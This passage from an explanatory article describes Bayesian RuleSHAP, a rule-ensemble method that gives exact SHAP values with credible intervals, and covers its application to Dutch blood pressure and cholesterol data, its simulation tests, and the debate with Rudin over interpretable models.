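The method then makes a rule from every combination of conditions along each path through a tree. A path with three conditions gives seven rules, compared with three in RuleFit. If a tree splits on A and then on B, the model can also use the rule "B" alone. Since the prior favours short rules, the model should use a conjunction only when the data require one.

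The set of rules is still fixed while the method estimates the weights. The added noise reduces overconfidence, but the final margins of error may still be too narrow.

### Credible intervals for SHAP values

The method draws thousands of sets of weights from the posterior. Each set defines a rule ensemble with its own SHAP values for every person. For each person, the middle 95 per cent of a feature's SHAP values across all draws forms a 95 per cent credible interval. Under the model's assumptions, this interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value.

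For a single rule, the interval follows from the rule's weight. Suppose 95 per cent of the draws give "A and B" a weight between 8 and 12. When both conditions hold, the SHAP value of A is 0.375 times the weight, so its interval runs from 3 to 4.5. With several rules, the program must add up the contributions within each draw before finding the interval, because the weights may offset one another. In the Boston data, HorseRule's two most important rules have weights of 24.1 and −21.9 and apply to almost the same areas, so in most of those areas their combined weight is only 2.2.

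RuleFit's importance scores are unsuitable for such intervals because they can't be negative. The sampling procedure almost never draws a weight of exactly 0, so even a useless feature has a positive importance in practically every draw, and its interval would always exclude 0. SHAP values can have either sign, so a useless feature's interval can extend on both sides of 0.

These intervals also cover more than the sampling error of methods such as Kernel SHAP. Several earlier methods estimate the error in the SHAP values of one fitted model. They don't measure how different the model might have been with other data, which a researcher studying risk factors needs to know.

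A common shortcut is to select features by aggregate SHAP and then test them with a linear regression on the same data. Spadaccini and colleagues tried this on 100 simulated datasets, keeping the eight features with the highest aggregate SHAP in each. Of the 309 noise features selected, 68 were statistically significant in the regression, a false positive rate of 22 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent. The selection step tends to keep noise features that happen to fit the sample, and the regression then finds the same accidental fit.

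### Blood pressure and cholesterol in Amsterdam

Spadaccini and colleagues applied Bayesian RuleSHAP to HELIUS, a health study of 21,570 people from several ethnic groups in the Netherlands. They predicted systolic blood pressure and total cholesterol from age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index (BMI), glucose, smoking and coffee drinking. As a check, they added four random noise features. When they fitted the final models to 10,000 people, none of the noise features had a significant SHAP value.

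For blood pressure, the model relied mostly on its linear terms and predicted about as well as ordinary linear regression. Blood pressure rose with age, BMI and glucose, in line with earlier studies. For cholesterol, linear regression was too rigid and predicted less well than the model.

The strongest interaction for cholesterol was between age and sex. To display it, Spadaccini and colleagues added each person's SHAP values for age and sex and plotted the sums against age. Women had notably higher values than men only at older ages, with the largest difference above 52. This fits earlier evidence that women's cholesterol rises after menopause, which happens at 50 or 51 on average in Western countries. In a linear regression on the same people, sex had almost no association with cholesterol (p = 0.72), probably because the regression estimated a single difference between the sexes for all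 ages.

Other results show why exact SHAP values are not evidence of causes. The model associated smoking with lower blood pressure and higher glucose with lower cholesterol, and ordinary linear regression found the same directions of effect. Earlier studies have also found the smoking association, which may come from errors in measuring smokers' blood pressure. Spadaccini and colleagues suggest that the glucose association may be misleading because they did not account for diabetes or its treatment. A credible interval doesn't reflect errors of this kind.

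### Simulations with known effects

Real data can't show whether the SHAP values are correct, so Spadaccini and colleagues also used a standard artificial formula by Jerome Friedman:

y = 10 sin(π x₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

The features range from 0 to 1. The formula includes an interaction between x₁ and x₂, a U-shaped effect of x₃ and linear effects of x₄ and x₅. The datasets also had 5 or 25 useless features. Random noise made up about 80 per cent of the variation in y, to resemble medical data.

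With small samples, Bayesian RuleSHAP recovered the linear effects and recognised the useless features better than HorseRule and random forests did. It did about as well as they did on the interaction but failed to detect the U-shaped effect of x₃. That effect has no overall upward or downward slope, so the linear term can't capture it. The rules can, but the noise added during rule generation hides the pattern when there are few cases. HorseRule and random forests recovered x₃ better, but they also found false effects for useless features. With larger samples, Bayesian RuleSHAP was as good as the other methods or better, including for x₃.

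The true SHAP value of x₃ ranges from −1.67 in the middle to +3.33 at the ends. Because of this failure, a researcher with a small sample could find that all the intervals for x₃ include 0 and wrongly conclude that x₃ has no effect.

A further test compared Bayesian RuleSHAP's credible intervals with those from HorseRule and BART (Bayesian Additive Regression Trees), which sums the predictions of many small trees. It used 100 datasets at each of three sizes, from 500 to 3,000 cases. Bayesian RuleSHAP's intervals excluded 0 least often for the useless features and most often for the real ones, as desired. BART separated the two groups least well.

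However, the test counted how often the intervals excluded 0, not how often they contained the true SHAP value. Intervals could pass this test and still be too narrow around a real effect. Spadaccini and colleagues say the intervals' coverage needs further study. The formula also suits their method, since two of its five real features have linear effects and the noise is normally distributed, as the method assumes.

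### How much there is to read

A Bayesian RuleSHAP model has about 10,000 terms, most of them rules with up to three conditions. No weight is ever exactly 0, so every rule stays in the model. In the simulations, the program drew 22,000 sets of weights and discarded the first 2,000. To inspect such a model directly, a reader would have to examine the remaining 20,000 sets, which contain about 200 million weights.

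In practice, people read the plots of SHAP values, so the rules make the calculation possible but no longer serve as an explanation. Fitting is also slow. On a high-performance cluster, it took about 40 minutes for 300 cases, six hours for 1,000 and almost five days for 5,000. Spadaccini and colleagues expect most applications to need fewer draws.

Pruning makes the rules easier to read. Nalenz and Villani approximated HorseRule's average weights with a sparser set, which left 106 terms for the Boston data. The R package pre, which offers the same SHAP formula for ordinary rule ensembles, selected only 12 rules to predict daily ozone levels from the weather and the date. The SHAP values of those rules are also exact, but they come without credible intervals.

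SHAP values are useful even for such a short list. Nine of the 12 ozone rules combine a wind speed above some threshold with a temperature at or below another, and their thresholds differ only slightly, so it is hard to add up their effects by eye. On the first day in the data, the SHAP values are −10.8 for temperature and only +0.1 for wind. The interaction values show that wind does matter that day, but its effects nearly cancel. It contributes +1.4 by itself, +0.5 together with sunshine, and −1.8 together with temperature.

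### Explaining another model

An analyst could fit Bayesian RuleSHAP to the outputs of an existing model, but the ensemble would then be a surrogate, and SHAP values that are exact for it could be wrong for the original model. For example, the LASSO fit described earlier gives the running model's rule a weight of 9 rather than 10. When both conditions hold, the formula then returns 3.375 for each instead of the correct 3.75.

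The credible intervals would not reveal such errors. They describe uncertainty about the weights within a chosen form of model, and that form may be unable to reproduce the original. A deterministic model's outputs also contain no noise, so the surrogate's misfit is systematic error, which the method would treat as noise. Spadaccini and colleagues do not test this use.

### Interpretable models instead of explanations

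Fitting a rule model first seems to follow Rudin's advice to use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that a separate explanation model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original. Bayesian RuleSHAP has no separate explanation model that could be unfaithful.

But the fitted model is far from what Rudin means by interpretable. She often measures interpretability by sparsity, since people can handle only about seven things at once, and her main example has three rules. No one can comprehend an ensemble with 10,000 terms, so it is a black box by her definition. She would also probably call its SHAP values "summaries of predictions", the term she prefers to "explanations" for outputs that show trends without showing how the model works.

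*Explainable AI for Trees*, a 2019 paper on TreeSHAP, argues for keeping a complex model. It recommends training accurate boosted trees and combining many exact local explanations into a global picture. In data on 14,407 Americans, this approach found that the difference in mortality risk between men and women was largest at age 60. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong doesn't apply to SHAP values, because they are not meant to replace the model. Her complaint that explanations leave out too much still applies, because SHAP values do not show how conditions combine.

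The two sides also disagree about accuracy. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful features. In her work on New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. The blood pressure results support her, since linear regression did about as well as the ensemble, but the cholesterol results do not support using a purely linear model. HorseRule had a better average rank than boosted trees and random forests on 16 datasets, which shows that rule ensembles can be accurate but does not show that short ones can be.

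Defenders of black boxes also argue that complex models find hidden patterns. Rudin replies that an interpretable model might find the same patterns, though she accepts that uninterpretable algorithms can help with discovery. The cholesterol result suggests a way to combine the two kinds of model. The large ensemble found the interaction between age and sex without anyone specifying it, but a single rule, such as "if female and over 52, then higher cholesterol", can express much of it. Researchers would need new data to test that rule, because reusing the same people would repeat the error that produced false positives in 22 per cent of the simulated tests.
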